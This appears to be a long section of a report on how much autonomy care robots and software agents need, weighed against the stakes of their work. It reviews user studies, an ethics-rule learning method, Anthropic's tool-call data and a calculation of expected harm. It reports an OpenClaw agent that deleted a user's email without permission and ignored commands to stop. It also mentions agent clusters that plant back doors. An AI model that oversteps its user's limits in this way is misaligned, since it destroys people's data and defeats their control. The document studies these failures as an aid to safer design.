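In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with conditions such as quadriplegia tried a robot arm that fed them fruit with a fork. In the low-autonomy version, the participant chose the piece of fruit, how the fork should spear it, when it should reach their mouth, and at what angle. In three other versions, the robot made one of the last three choices. The researchers sometimes had the robot make mistakes, such as failing to pick up the fruit at the first attempt.

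The participants showed no statistically significant preference between the versions, and neither did eight more people who watched videos. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real preference. Participants said the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but automating a single step did not noticeably reduce it. Those with more severe impairments gave higher ratings on the questions about autonomy.

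Even the low-autonomy version left every movement to the robot. One participant, who had used a robot arm with no autonomous features, estimated that steering a piece of fruit to his mouth with that arm would take 45 minutes, whereas the trials averaged a minute and a half. Another participant wanted to give one command and have the robot "decide everything else" except the speed.

A later version of the system let users change how much they controlled during the meal. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a man with quadriplegia who used it at home for ten meals over five days. In some lighting the robot misjudged where his face was, and he didn't want a fork coming near his eyes, so he steered the arm himself, which took many small movements. He then changed the arm's resting position so that he could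 bring the fork to his mouth by turning one joint with one button press. But he said "Totally automate that" when the researchers showed him the settings that told the robot where his wheelchair and bed were.

He found the robot empowering even though he estimated that eating with it took three times as long. He wanted to choose when to control it closely and when to let it act on its own, so no fixed level of autonomy would have suited him. He could also tell when the robot was going wrong, and researchers were there to help when he couldn't fix it.

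### Whose robot it is

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a Stretch robot. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores without a command. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations and then did them alone. A hired professional steered the third remotely, and the user steered the fourth. Participants rated each version on six questions about their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. A statistical model fitted to the ratings gives the following scores on a five-point scale.

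| Robot | Acts by itself | Third party programs or steers it | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| User steers it | No | No | 3.4 |
| User teaches it | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Hired operator steers it | No | Yes | 1.4 |
| Fully autonomous, programmed by the maker | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |

Involving a third party reduced the sense of agency by about 2 points, more than twice the effect of letting the robot act by itself. Once a third party was involved, the robot's autonomy made almost no difference. Participants who trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher.

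The participants also ranked the four robots for several household tasks. For the low-risk tasks of watering plants and fetching the post, they preferred the two robots that act by themselves. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother while the user was out of town, their most common first choice was the robot they steered themselves. That robot was overwhelmingly their first choice for the high-risk tasks of making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the user's medicine after surgery. The fully autonomous robot came last for both high-risk tasks.

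These results fit the usual view that people should keep more control as the stakes rise. They are weaker evidence about how much autonomy a robot needs, because steering a robot in the survey took the participants no time or effort, whereas the daughter can't spend the afternoon steering one. The participants were also all between 18 and 34, and none had used the robots they ranked.

Another difficulty with the board game is that the son or daughter ranked the robots. A daughter who teaches the care robot its chores may feel in control of it. But her mother didn't program it, so if the model applies to her, she may feel no more in control of it than of a robot programmed at the factory.

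### What older people ask for

Studies suggest that older people want to hand over chores but keep a veto. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, 12 people aged 60 to 97 watched and used a robot that a researcher steered with a game controller to imitate voice control. They wanted it to clean, recharge itself and look for hazards on its own, and to fetch a bottle of water on command without being steered. In tests described in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, older users completed their tasks in each of two autonomy modes but generally preferred to take an active part.

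Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture, wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unprompted help with routines such as taking medicine, or when their hands were full, but otherwise wanted it to wait for a request.

A robot that follows these wishes has less independence and authority and needs different skills, but its task may be just as broad. If it asked about 60 small decisions in a four-hour afternoon, it would interrupt the mother every four minutes. To ask about only the five that matter to her, it has to know that she cares who moves her photographs but not which cup it uses, and it has to notice when she is too upset to answer.

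### A woman on a chair

*Granny and the robots* asks how far a care robot should go when a mother in its care starts to climb onto a chair at the kitchen cupboard. The robot might warn her. Its makers could also program it to restrain her gently, but the Sharkeys fear this could be a step towards "authoritarian robotics".

| Response | What the robot has to judge | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
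| Do nothing | That the climb is safe enough, or that the risk is hers to take | She falls |
| Warn her | That she is about to climb and hasn't noticed the danger | The voice startles her, or she learns to ignore it |
| Call someone | That the danger justifies an interruption, and whom to tell | Nobody answers until she is down again |
| Block her | That a fall is likely, that blocking is safer, and that she may be overruled | She falls against the robot, or can no longer use her own kitchen |

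A robot that can't recognise climbing needs no judgement to do nothing. If a robot can recognise it, its designers have to decide when it should stay silent, and that silence is then partly to blame for a fall.

*The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) says that the right response to someone opening a drawer of knives depends on the person. A carer may be obliged to restrain someone with severe suicidal tendencies, but even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating for someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home. A robot whose camera detects the open drawer therefore also needs information about the person to respond appropriately.

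Calling the daughter leaves the judgement to someone who knows her mother. But the climb takes 20 seconds, so a call is more useful after a fall than before one. A call also tells the daughter what her mother is doing. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) quotes an older person who wanted AI agents to tell other people "I'm a happy person". The mother might not want her daughter to hear about it every time she climbs on a chair.

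Blocking requires the most confidence. Suppose one climb in 500 ends in a serious fall. A robot that blocked every climb would stop 499 harmless ones for each fall it prevented. If it could pick out the riskiest tenth of climbs, and these included half the falls, it would still stop 99 harmless climbs for each fall. It would also have to block a woman balanced on one foot without knocking her over.

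Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, objects that slippery-slope arguments about care robots need a closer look at how likely the worst outcomes are. But each new version of a robot may plausibly block a little more of what people try to do, because a family may sue the manufacturer over a broken hip but is unlikely to sue because the robot stopped someone from climbing onto a chair.

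A robot with broad enough abilities could often avoid the choice by working out that she wants the biscuit tin and offering to get it down. This would protect her hip and respect her wishes, unless she wants to get it down herself.

### Rules learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who designed the medicine reminder EthEl, have tried to keep a robot's moral choices narrow. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns a rule from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Each possible action gets a whole-number score for how well it satisfies each duty, such as preventing harm. Let $\Delta d_i$ be how much better action $a_1$ does than action $a_2$ on duty $i$. The rule consists of one or more clauses, each with a minimum $v_{ij}$ for every duty, and it prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ if

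$$\Delta d_i \ge v_{ij} \text{ for every duty } i, \text{ in at least one clause } j.$$

Suppose each action is scored from −1 to 1 on two duties, preventing harm and respecting the patient's wishes. When the mother refuses a vitamin, ethicists prefer accepting her refusal, which is equal to phoning a nurse on harm and 2 points better on her wishes. When she refuses a heart tablet, they prefer phoning, which is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on her wishes. The program starts with a rule that allows every preference, then raises the minimum score differences until the rule no longer allows the wrong ones. The resulting rule prefers an action that is at least 1 point better on harm, or one that is no more than 1 point worse on either duty. Anderson and Anderson work through the same pattern of scores for a car that can take over from its driver.

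The rule extends to new cases, but two examples aren't enough to settle all of them. If phoning about some other tablet scores 1 point better than accepting on harm but 2 points worse on her wishes, the rule ranks each option above the other. Ethicists would have to supply another case to settle which is better.

The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz used this method on a small humanoid robot for eldercare. The robot could recharge, look for tasks, remind a patient to take medicine, engage with her, warn her if she refused, or notify an overseer. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows the robot's table of scores for each action under each duty, in which a reminder ranks first. The robot updates its choice about ten times a second, so it can drop a reminder when something more urgent comes up. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson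 and Berenz, 2018) describes runs of the method in simulation and on the real robot.

To test the learned rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four subject areas. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This result makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because 60% of the questions came from cases used to train it and one of the ethicists had worked on the project.

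The method works well for conflicts among a few known actions, and its designers can trace each choice back to the cases behind it. It can't consider an action missing from the list, such as fetching the biscuit tin. It also needs something else to turn a camera picture into scores, which is most of the difficulty in the case of the woman on the chair. The Andersons think that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. That limit is sensible, but ethicists might well disagree about the chair, and a robot that stood still for that reason would not help the woman as she climbed.

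Care ethics, which judges actions by how people attend to one another's needs, requires more of a robot. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and seeing how the person responds. The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe has used these ideas as criteria for designing care robots. By this standard, a robot giving good care must deliver a reminder on time and also notice whether it helped or upset her. Pirni and colleagues add autonomy and vulnerability as guiding principles, to be considered together in each situation. Their approach suits the mother's afternoon better than a fixed list does, but it requires more breadth and would be much harder to test.

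### Who sets the permissions

The evidence is thinnest on what people like the mother want. *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* included seven people with cognitive impairments but excluded anyone diagnosed with dementia. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review that covers people with dementia, reports that some studies found robots could support users' sense of control, for example by helping them remember things. Other studies in the review raised the concern that robots could impose control from outside.

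A person with dementia can keep the right to make some decisions after losing the right to make others. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines capacity in relation to a particular decision at a particular time. The mother may be able to choose her lunch but not manage her savings, and she may follow a conversation about the boiler at two o'clock but not at five. Others must assume that she has capacity unless there is evidence that she doesn't, and an unwise choice is not enough evidence, so she is entitled to climb on the chair if she understands that she could fall.

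In practice, whoever has the robot's password sets its permissions, probably the daughter, but buying a robot gives her no legal authority over her mother. She can have that authority if her mother, while still able to, made her an attorney for health and welfare decisions, but it covers only decisions her mother can't make. Without an attorney, carers must generally act in the mother's best interests, taking account of her wishes and considering less restrictive options. Confining her to the flat may need formal authorisation. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a robot could bypass such procedures and amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial". A setting on the daughter's phone that keeps the front door locked could confine her mother in this way without anyone intending it.

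The mother's capacity changes during the day, so a robot whose permissions depended on it would have to keep assessing her. Even doctors find this difficult, and it would give the robot a great deal of authority. Fixed permissions avoid this, but they will either restrict her too much when she is most capable or protect her too little when she is least capable.

*Granny and the robots* describes a smart home, built for one man with dementia, that largely avoided the problem. It turned off the cooker or taps if he left them running, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted care staff in the building. The system never had to judge his capacity, because he remained free to act and its last step was to call a person. The mother has no care staff in her building. The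 designers consulted the man's daughter and care workers at length, but the Sharkeys don't mention anyone consulting him.

The mother could choose some settings in advance, while she is well. This would help with choices she can foresee, such as whether the robot may come into the bathroom, but would work less well for others. For example, she might be thinking of a January night when she agrees to let the robot stand in front of the door if she tries to leave, and then find it there on a June afternoon when she wants to sit in the garden.

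Relatives may also want something different from what the person being helped wants. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked residents, relatives and others about a robot that reminds residents to go to therapy. Everyone agreed that a resident's refusal should prevail, but every group except the residents stressed that the robot should first try to persuade the resident.

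If the daughter wants the robot to stop her mother from climbing on chairs and her mother objects, someone other than the robot should first determine whether the mother understands the risk. Preferably, the daughter wouldn't decide this alone, since she is the one who is worried. Until that is settled, the robot could warn the mother and phone the daughter, but it shouldn't stop the mother from climbing. This default accepts some risk of a broken hip, but blocking her would take the decision away before anyone had established that she couldn't make it.

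## How much autonomy home assistants and software agents use in practice

Few people live with a care robot, but many already let software agents read their mail, write their code and do some of their shopping. The companies that run these agents keep records of what they do, so researchers can check whether people let agents act more independently where less can go wrong. Unlike a care robot, an agent that sorts mail does no physical work, and its user is usually sitting at a screen. But its tasks can be just as hard to list in advance.

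### A million tool calls

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper analyzes 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's Claude models through its programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running code, sending a message or looking up a record.

Claude read each call in its context and gave it two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could do substantial harm, so the score is close to what this report calls stakes. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. It gave these examples from the extremes:

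| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking automatically that computer systems are healthy | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Monitoring email and flagging urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Stealing credentials as a security exercise | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
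| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting back doors that leak secret access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Some of these pairs fit the claim well. Agents that send reminders or watch an inbox act mostly on their own, while those that handle medical records or reactive chemicals mostly follow instructions someone has just given them.

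The back doors are a counterexample, with the highest risk in the table and nearly the highest autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many such clusters are evaluations, in which somebody tests an agent in a made-up setting. Restaurant bookings are the opposite kind of counterexample, because a wrong booking does very little harm, yet they scored only 3 to 4 for autonomy, as did minor changes to code.

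Across the ten clusters, risk and autonomy have a correlation of −0.47, or −0.86 without the back doors. The way Anthropic chose the examples could produce a negative correlation even if risk and autonomy were unrelated, so these figures may not support the claim. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half of them high-risk and half highly autonomous, with no connection between the two. Then 25 are high on both, 25 on risk alone, 25 on autonomy alone and 25 on neither. A list of clusters that are high on at least one measure omits the last group, so every low-risk cluster on it is highly autonomous, compared with half of the high-risk ones.

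Anthropic's plot of all the clusters is better evidence. Nearly all the actions are low-risk, and their autonomy scores vary widely, from 3 or 4 for bookings to above 6 for sorting customers' requests. Only a few clusters score high on both risk and autonomy, but high-risk clusters are rare, so this would be true even if the two scores were unrelated. The plot does show that low-risk actions can involve almost any amount of autonomy.

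A low autonomy score may also have little to do with how dangerous the setting is. An agent that retrieves medical records scores low because it fetches a particular record when a staff member asks for it. It might score just as low if it were fetching library loans.

The autonomy score also mostly measures independence rather than breadth. Sending a reminder takes hardly any breadth, and an automatic health check resembles the shutdown valve. So even the clusters that fit the slogan provide little evidence about the narrower version of C1, that useful help needs more breadth than many dangerous jobs do.

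### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic also sorted the tool calls by the complexity of the agent's task, which is closer to breadth. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

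One explanation is that approving every step of a long task takes too much time. If checking an action takes ten seconds, approving five steps takes less than a minute, but approving 500 takes 83 minutes. Anthropic's other explanation is that complex tasks tend to come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Under either explanation, people supervise less closely as the work gets longer and more varied, even on sensitive work such as looking for security flaws. This fits the argument from P1 to C1 better than the cluster scores do, because in that argument autonomy depends on the variety of the work, not its harmlessness.

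More experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tend to give it more autonomy. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can tell it to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder work that needs more correction, and anyone who reaches 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it.

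The agent stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% of its stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and asked for approval before acting in 11%.

These questions are useful because a programmer is usually there to answer them. P4 is mostly false for programming. If a care robot got an equally vague instruction while the daughter was in a meeting, it would have to choose or leave the matter undecided. The records of Claude Code therefore probably understate how much an agent would have to decide if it did similarly varied work with nobody there to ask.

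### Why use doesn't show need

All of this is exercised autonomy. A person might let an agent run without approval because the job is impossible otherwise, because a mistake would hardly matter, or because she is tired of clicking "yes". Only in the first case does the job require autonomy, but the logs look the same in all three.

Some of Anthropic's figures suggest that agents often need little autonomy to be useful. Newer users approved at least some actions by hand in about 80% of their sessions, and many evidently found the agent useful enough to come back, so an agent that keeps asking for approval was good enough for those users and tasks.

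Agents could also have done more on their own than they did. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes in October 2025, or longer than about 45 minutes by January 2026. The research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. These figures are not directly comparable, because the turns are measured by how long the agent runs and the tasks by how long they would take a person. But the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each model release, so users' habits and the product's design probably mattered as well as the models' capability.

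A newer study comes closer to comparing the two on the same task. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions in which people had given nearly the same opening request to the search company Perplexity's search tool and to its agent, Computer. The agent worked alone for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search tool. The researchers estimate that the agent cut the time to finish a matched task from 269 minutes to 36.

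People can do the same job with amounts of machine autonomy that differ by a factor of nearly 50. With the search tool, a person plans the work and carries out most of the steps herself. She needs an agent if she can't spare four and a half hours, just as the care robot needs more autonomy when the daughter can give it less of her afternoon.

Researchers could measure required autonomy by randomly assigning users to approve every action, only the consequential ones, or none. They could then see how much oversight people tolerate before doing the work themselves or giving up on it.

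### What the sample leaves out

Anthropic acknowledges that its data covers only calls to its own models, and that nearly half of those calls were for software engineering. No other field made up more than a few percent. People can test code and usually undo a change to it, so they may trust an agent with code long before they trust one with a contract or a diagnosis, even if the stakes are the same.

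The scores are also a model's judgement. Privacy rules kept researchers from reading the underlying data, and Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as measurements. Cryptocurrency trading, for example, scored 2.2 for risk, well below deploying a bug fix. That would be strange if real money was involved, but Anthropic can't tell whether anybody carried out the trades.

The sampling favours long jobs, since a programming task that takes 200 calls counts 200 times as much as a reminder that takes one. Anthropic couldn't link separate calls from customers' agents into whole sessions, so it couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work at the end. It also dropped clusters with too few customers, which would hide unusual deployments, such as an early attempt to run a care robot.

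Its figures on safeguards have the same weaknesses. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person in the loop. In the sample, 0.8% of calls, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but these also concern programming.

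### Other counts of what agents do

Other large studies measure different things, and only some of them bear on whether low stakes go with high autonomy.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented the design of 30 widely used agents, which shows how much autonomy they permit. It used a five-level scale, from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5). Ordinary chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3. The five agents that control a web browser were at levels 4 to 5, and two of them gave the user no way to intervene once a task had started. Business agents were often at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them.

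Several agents asked for approval at the riskier steps. Four browser agents asked only at points such as logging in or paying, and three programming tools asked before editing files or running commands. ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser, Comet, went ahead without it. The Index is based on public documents and developers' answers, not on tests of the agents. It also leaves out specialised agents and any below level 2, so it has no software equivalent of the shutdown valve to compare with the general-purpose agents.

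In Perplexity's earlier study, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified the requests of 100,000 people who used the agent in Comet between July and October 2025. Personal matters made up 55% of requests, work 30% and education 16%.

People asked the agent to search far more often than to book or send anything. Of the requests about flights, 93% involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. Of those about email, 49% involved searching and 9.6% involved sending. Anyone looking for a flight searches many times before buying a ticket, with or without an agent, so the gap doesn't by itself show that people are reluctant to hand over the consequential step.

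Some of the other figures show the opposite pattern. About 31% of email requests involved deleting messages or unsubscribing. Completing applications was involved in 66% of job-hunting requests, while only 25% of restaurant requests involved a booking, even though a badly written application can matter more than a badly chosen restaurant. Yang and colleagues warn against using their data to measure how much people automate, since a user may break up a task and give the agent only part of it.

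*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents on public servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65%. The share for general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser, rose from 41% to 50%.

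These figures describe authority and breadth, or what an agent could do. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the tool.

Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work, such as managing computer systems. Stein measured stakes with a survey in which American workers rated the consequences of their own decisions. A curve fitted to these ratings explains only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools an occupation has, so developers don't seem to be avoiding high-stakes work in any simple way. Finance has more tools than its stakes would predict. But within risky occupations, the tools tend to do the safer tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

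| Source | What it counts | What it measures | How that relates to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single actions by agents | Exercised autonomy | Autonomy varies widely among low-risk actions; few actions are high-risk |
| Staufer and colleagues | Documented features of 30 agents | Permitted autonomy | Some agents ask only at risky steps |
| Yang and colleagues on Comet | People's requests | Which tasks people delegate | More searching than booking, but also many deletions and applications |
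| Yang and colleagues on Computer | Minutes of work without a person | Exercised autonomy | Risk not scored |
| Stein | Published and downloaded tools | Available authority and breadth | Mostly medium stakes, with extra tools in finance |

Of these sources, only the Index shows approvals reserved for consequential steps, and there it was mostly developers who made that choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of people who work in software, suggests that users think similarly. Whether they gave permission depended partly on risk, and they cared whether they could undo an action and find out afterwards what had happened. This is evidence that lower stakes make people more willing to permit autonomy, which is a weaker claim than C1.

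Some evidence suggests that supervising an agent is a burden in everyday use. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled each post by what the writer cared about and whether they got it. People were mostly satisfied when they described what the agent had delivered, but mostly dissatisfied when they described supervising it. Reddit users who post about an agent are hardly typical, but their complaints suggest that an agent can do good work and still take up too much of its user's attention.

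### What home assistants may do without asking

Neither Anthropic's study nor Perplexity's covers the assistants people already have at home. Stein mentions Alexa and Siri only as examples of low autonomy, because they ask for the user's input at most steps. Amazon's and Google's newer assistants, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, run on language models and can handle much less specific requests.

The most independent work home assistants do is still fairly narrow, like a robot vacuum's. An owner can set a routine that turns off the lights at eleven and turns down the heating, and the assistant carries it out every night without asking. Gemini for Home can build such a routine from a spoken description, which saves the owner from working through a menu, but she still decides what the routine should do.

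Alexa+ is meant to do more on its own. When Amazon announced it in February 2025, it gave the example of a broken oven. The assistant would find a repairer on the web, arrange the visit and report back, without the owner having to supervise. In the mother's flat, an assistant like this would at least have a record of whether anyone had booked someone to look at the boiler.

Both companies' assistants have generally asked for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door but not before locking it, and Alexa owners can require a code for purchases. These settings vary by device and change with updates. The checks apply where most households would want them, to actions that could let in a burglar or spend money. Turning off the heating needs no PIN, though it could be more dangerous than an accidental purchase for an older woman alone in winter.

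### What personal agents may do without asking

Personal agents with access to mail, calendars and payment details can do more, such as looking up the facts for an email, writing it and sending it. People use them to book dinner, plan trips and sort their inboxes, according to AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes handing his email, flight tracking and daily tasks to an agent called Instinct, which he found extremely useful and slightly alarming.

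Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. At one extreme, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve actions in advance. Claude, its desktop version Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex also asked often, though Claude and Codex seemed to let a second model review some actions instead. At the other extreme, users couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. The agent can still ask for approval at checkout, as described in the Index, because OpenAI, not the user, decides where it has to ask.

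The default settings can also be cautious. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, tested as installed, summarises new mail for the user and never replies to it. A user can still tell the agent to do much more.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a third arrangement, besides having the user approve each action or having a model review them. The user writes lasting rules about what the agent may spend, send, delete or read. As with Kaplow's rules, the effort of writing them is worthwhile for things that happen often. The daughter could easily write "Never spend more than £20 without asking", but she would need much longer to write a rule for which of her mother's letters the agent may open.

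Most people want to approve an agent's purchases themselves. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, cites a survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which one in ten consumers said they would trust an agent to complete purchases without their approval. But an agent needs access to be useful, and Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, notes that people who want the most from a shopping agent have to give up more of their privacy. People often grant that access before deciding what the agent may do with it.

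### The agent that deleted an inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to confirm before acting, Fortune (2026) reported, citing her posts. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had tried the same setup on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well enough that she trusted it.

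Her real inbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that her instruction to ask first was lost during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software shortens the earlier part to make room. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

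Nearly everything known about the accident comes from Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. The damage is less certain than the cause. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete them despite repeated commands to stop.

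Yue's mail account let the agent do more than she had permitted. The account accepted deletions from the agent, and the only limit on them was a sentence in the agent's context, so the limit was lost when compaction removed that sentence. A lock on deletion in the mail software would have survived, because it wouldn't have depended on the model's context. Twelve of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed enforce permissions this way, with ordinary code or by stopping to ask the user.

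The job didn't require as much autonomy as the agent used. To tidy an inbox, an agent needs broad enough abilities to tell a receipt from an important letter and to read thousands of messages without help, but it doesn't need to delete anything by itself. This agent could have put its suggestions in a folder for Yue to review and empty in a few minutes, which is roughly what she had asked for.

She was watching as it happened and couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. The daughter, at her desk half an hour from the flat, couldn't have done that.

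## How small errors in ordinary settings add up

Most of a care robot's mistakes are probably trivial, but a robot that acts alone all day can make a lot of them, often with nobody there to catch them. The harm from one error is therefore a poor guide to the harm over a year. This is why the triviality of single mistakes doesn't refute P5, the premise that autonomy adds risk which people miss when they call a setting "benign".

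### A sum for one year

The expected harm from a machine over a year is roughly

$$n \times p \times (1 - c) \times h.$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions the AI takes, $p$ is the chance that an action goes wrong in a way that could do harm, $c$ is the share of those errors that someone notices and undoes in time, and $h$ is the average harm from the rest. The stakes of a job affect the total only through $h$, which also depends on how vulnerable the people nearby are. If a robot leaves the corner of a rug turned up, a 30-year-old woman may stumble over it, while her grandmother may fall and break a hip.

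Suppose a home robot takes 200 actions a day and makes one harmful error per 10,000 actions. It takes 73,000 actions a year, so it makes 7.3 harmful errors. Suppose also that a team carries out a dangerous procedure 50 times a year and makes a harmful error one time in 1,000. That is 0.05 errors a year, or one every 20 years. If nobody catches any of these errors, the procedure's errors must be 146 times as bad on average (7.3/0.05) for the procedure to cause as much total harm each year as the robot.

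All four inputs are made up for illustration, and changing any of them changes the answer in proportion.

| Change to the inputs | Home errors a year | Procedure errors a year | How many times worse a procedure error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 0.05 | 146 |
| The home robot errs one time in 1,000 | 73 | 0.05 | 1,460 |
| The home robot errs one time in 100,000 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 14.6 |
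| Someone catches nine in ten home errors | 0.73 | 0.05 | 14.6 |
| The team does the procedure 5,000 times a year | 7.3 | 5 | 1.46 |

A factor of 146 is not enough by itself to defend P5. If each home error costs £20, about the price of a spoiled lunch and a broken jug, the robot does £146 of harm a year. If an error in the procedure kills someone, and a death counts as £2 million (roughly the figure British transport economists use), the procedure's expected cost is £100,000 a year. The sceptic is therefore right about any single home where every error is small.

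### Rare errors that do most of the harm

Suppose that 999 home errors in 1,000 cost £5 and the other one costs £50,000, because the mother falls over the robot or gets a double dose of her heart tablets. The small errors then come to £36 a year and the serious ones to £365. Serious errors make up about nine-tenths of the expected harm, even though one would happen in her flat only about once in 137 years. The daughter would probably never see one and would reasonably think the robot harmless, while a manufacturer with a million robots would hear of 20 a day.

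Most of the harm in a benign setting can therefore come from unusual errors. For example, the Tokyo Fire Department's public warning *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！* (2019) reports two fires that started after a robot vacuum pushed an electric heater against something flammable. A vacuum can also turn the heater round as it pushes, or catch the cord and drag it. The department advises people to unplug the heater before letting the vacuum run by itself. Someone pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner would probably have noticed the heater move and put it back.

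If a person watching the home robot would catch nine in ten of its errors, then 0.73 of the 7.3 errors would do harm even with someone watching. The other 6.6 do harm only because nobody is watching, so they are the risk that autonomy adds. A person who gets bored and looks away would catch fewer errors, so autonomy would add less risk.

Repeated errors can also do more harm than the formula implies. Missing one tablet often makes no difference, but missing the same tablet every morning for a fortnight may put the mother in hospital. Similarly, a robot may be right each time it accepts her refusal of water, but she may still be dehydrated by the end of the week.

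### Sixteen right answers in a row

The result depends heavily on $p$, which is hard to measure when it is small. By a standard rule of thumb, a robot has to complete about 30,000 actions without a harmful error before its maker can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below one in 10,000. One robot performing 200 actions a day would need five months to complete that many.

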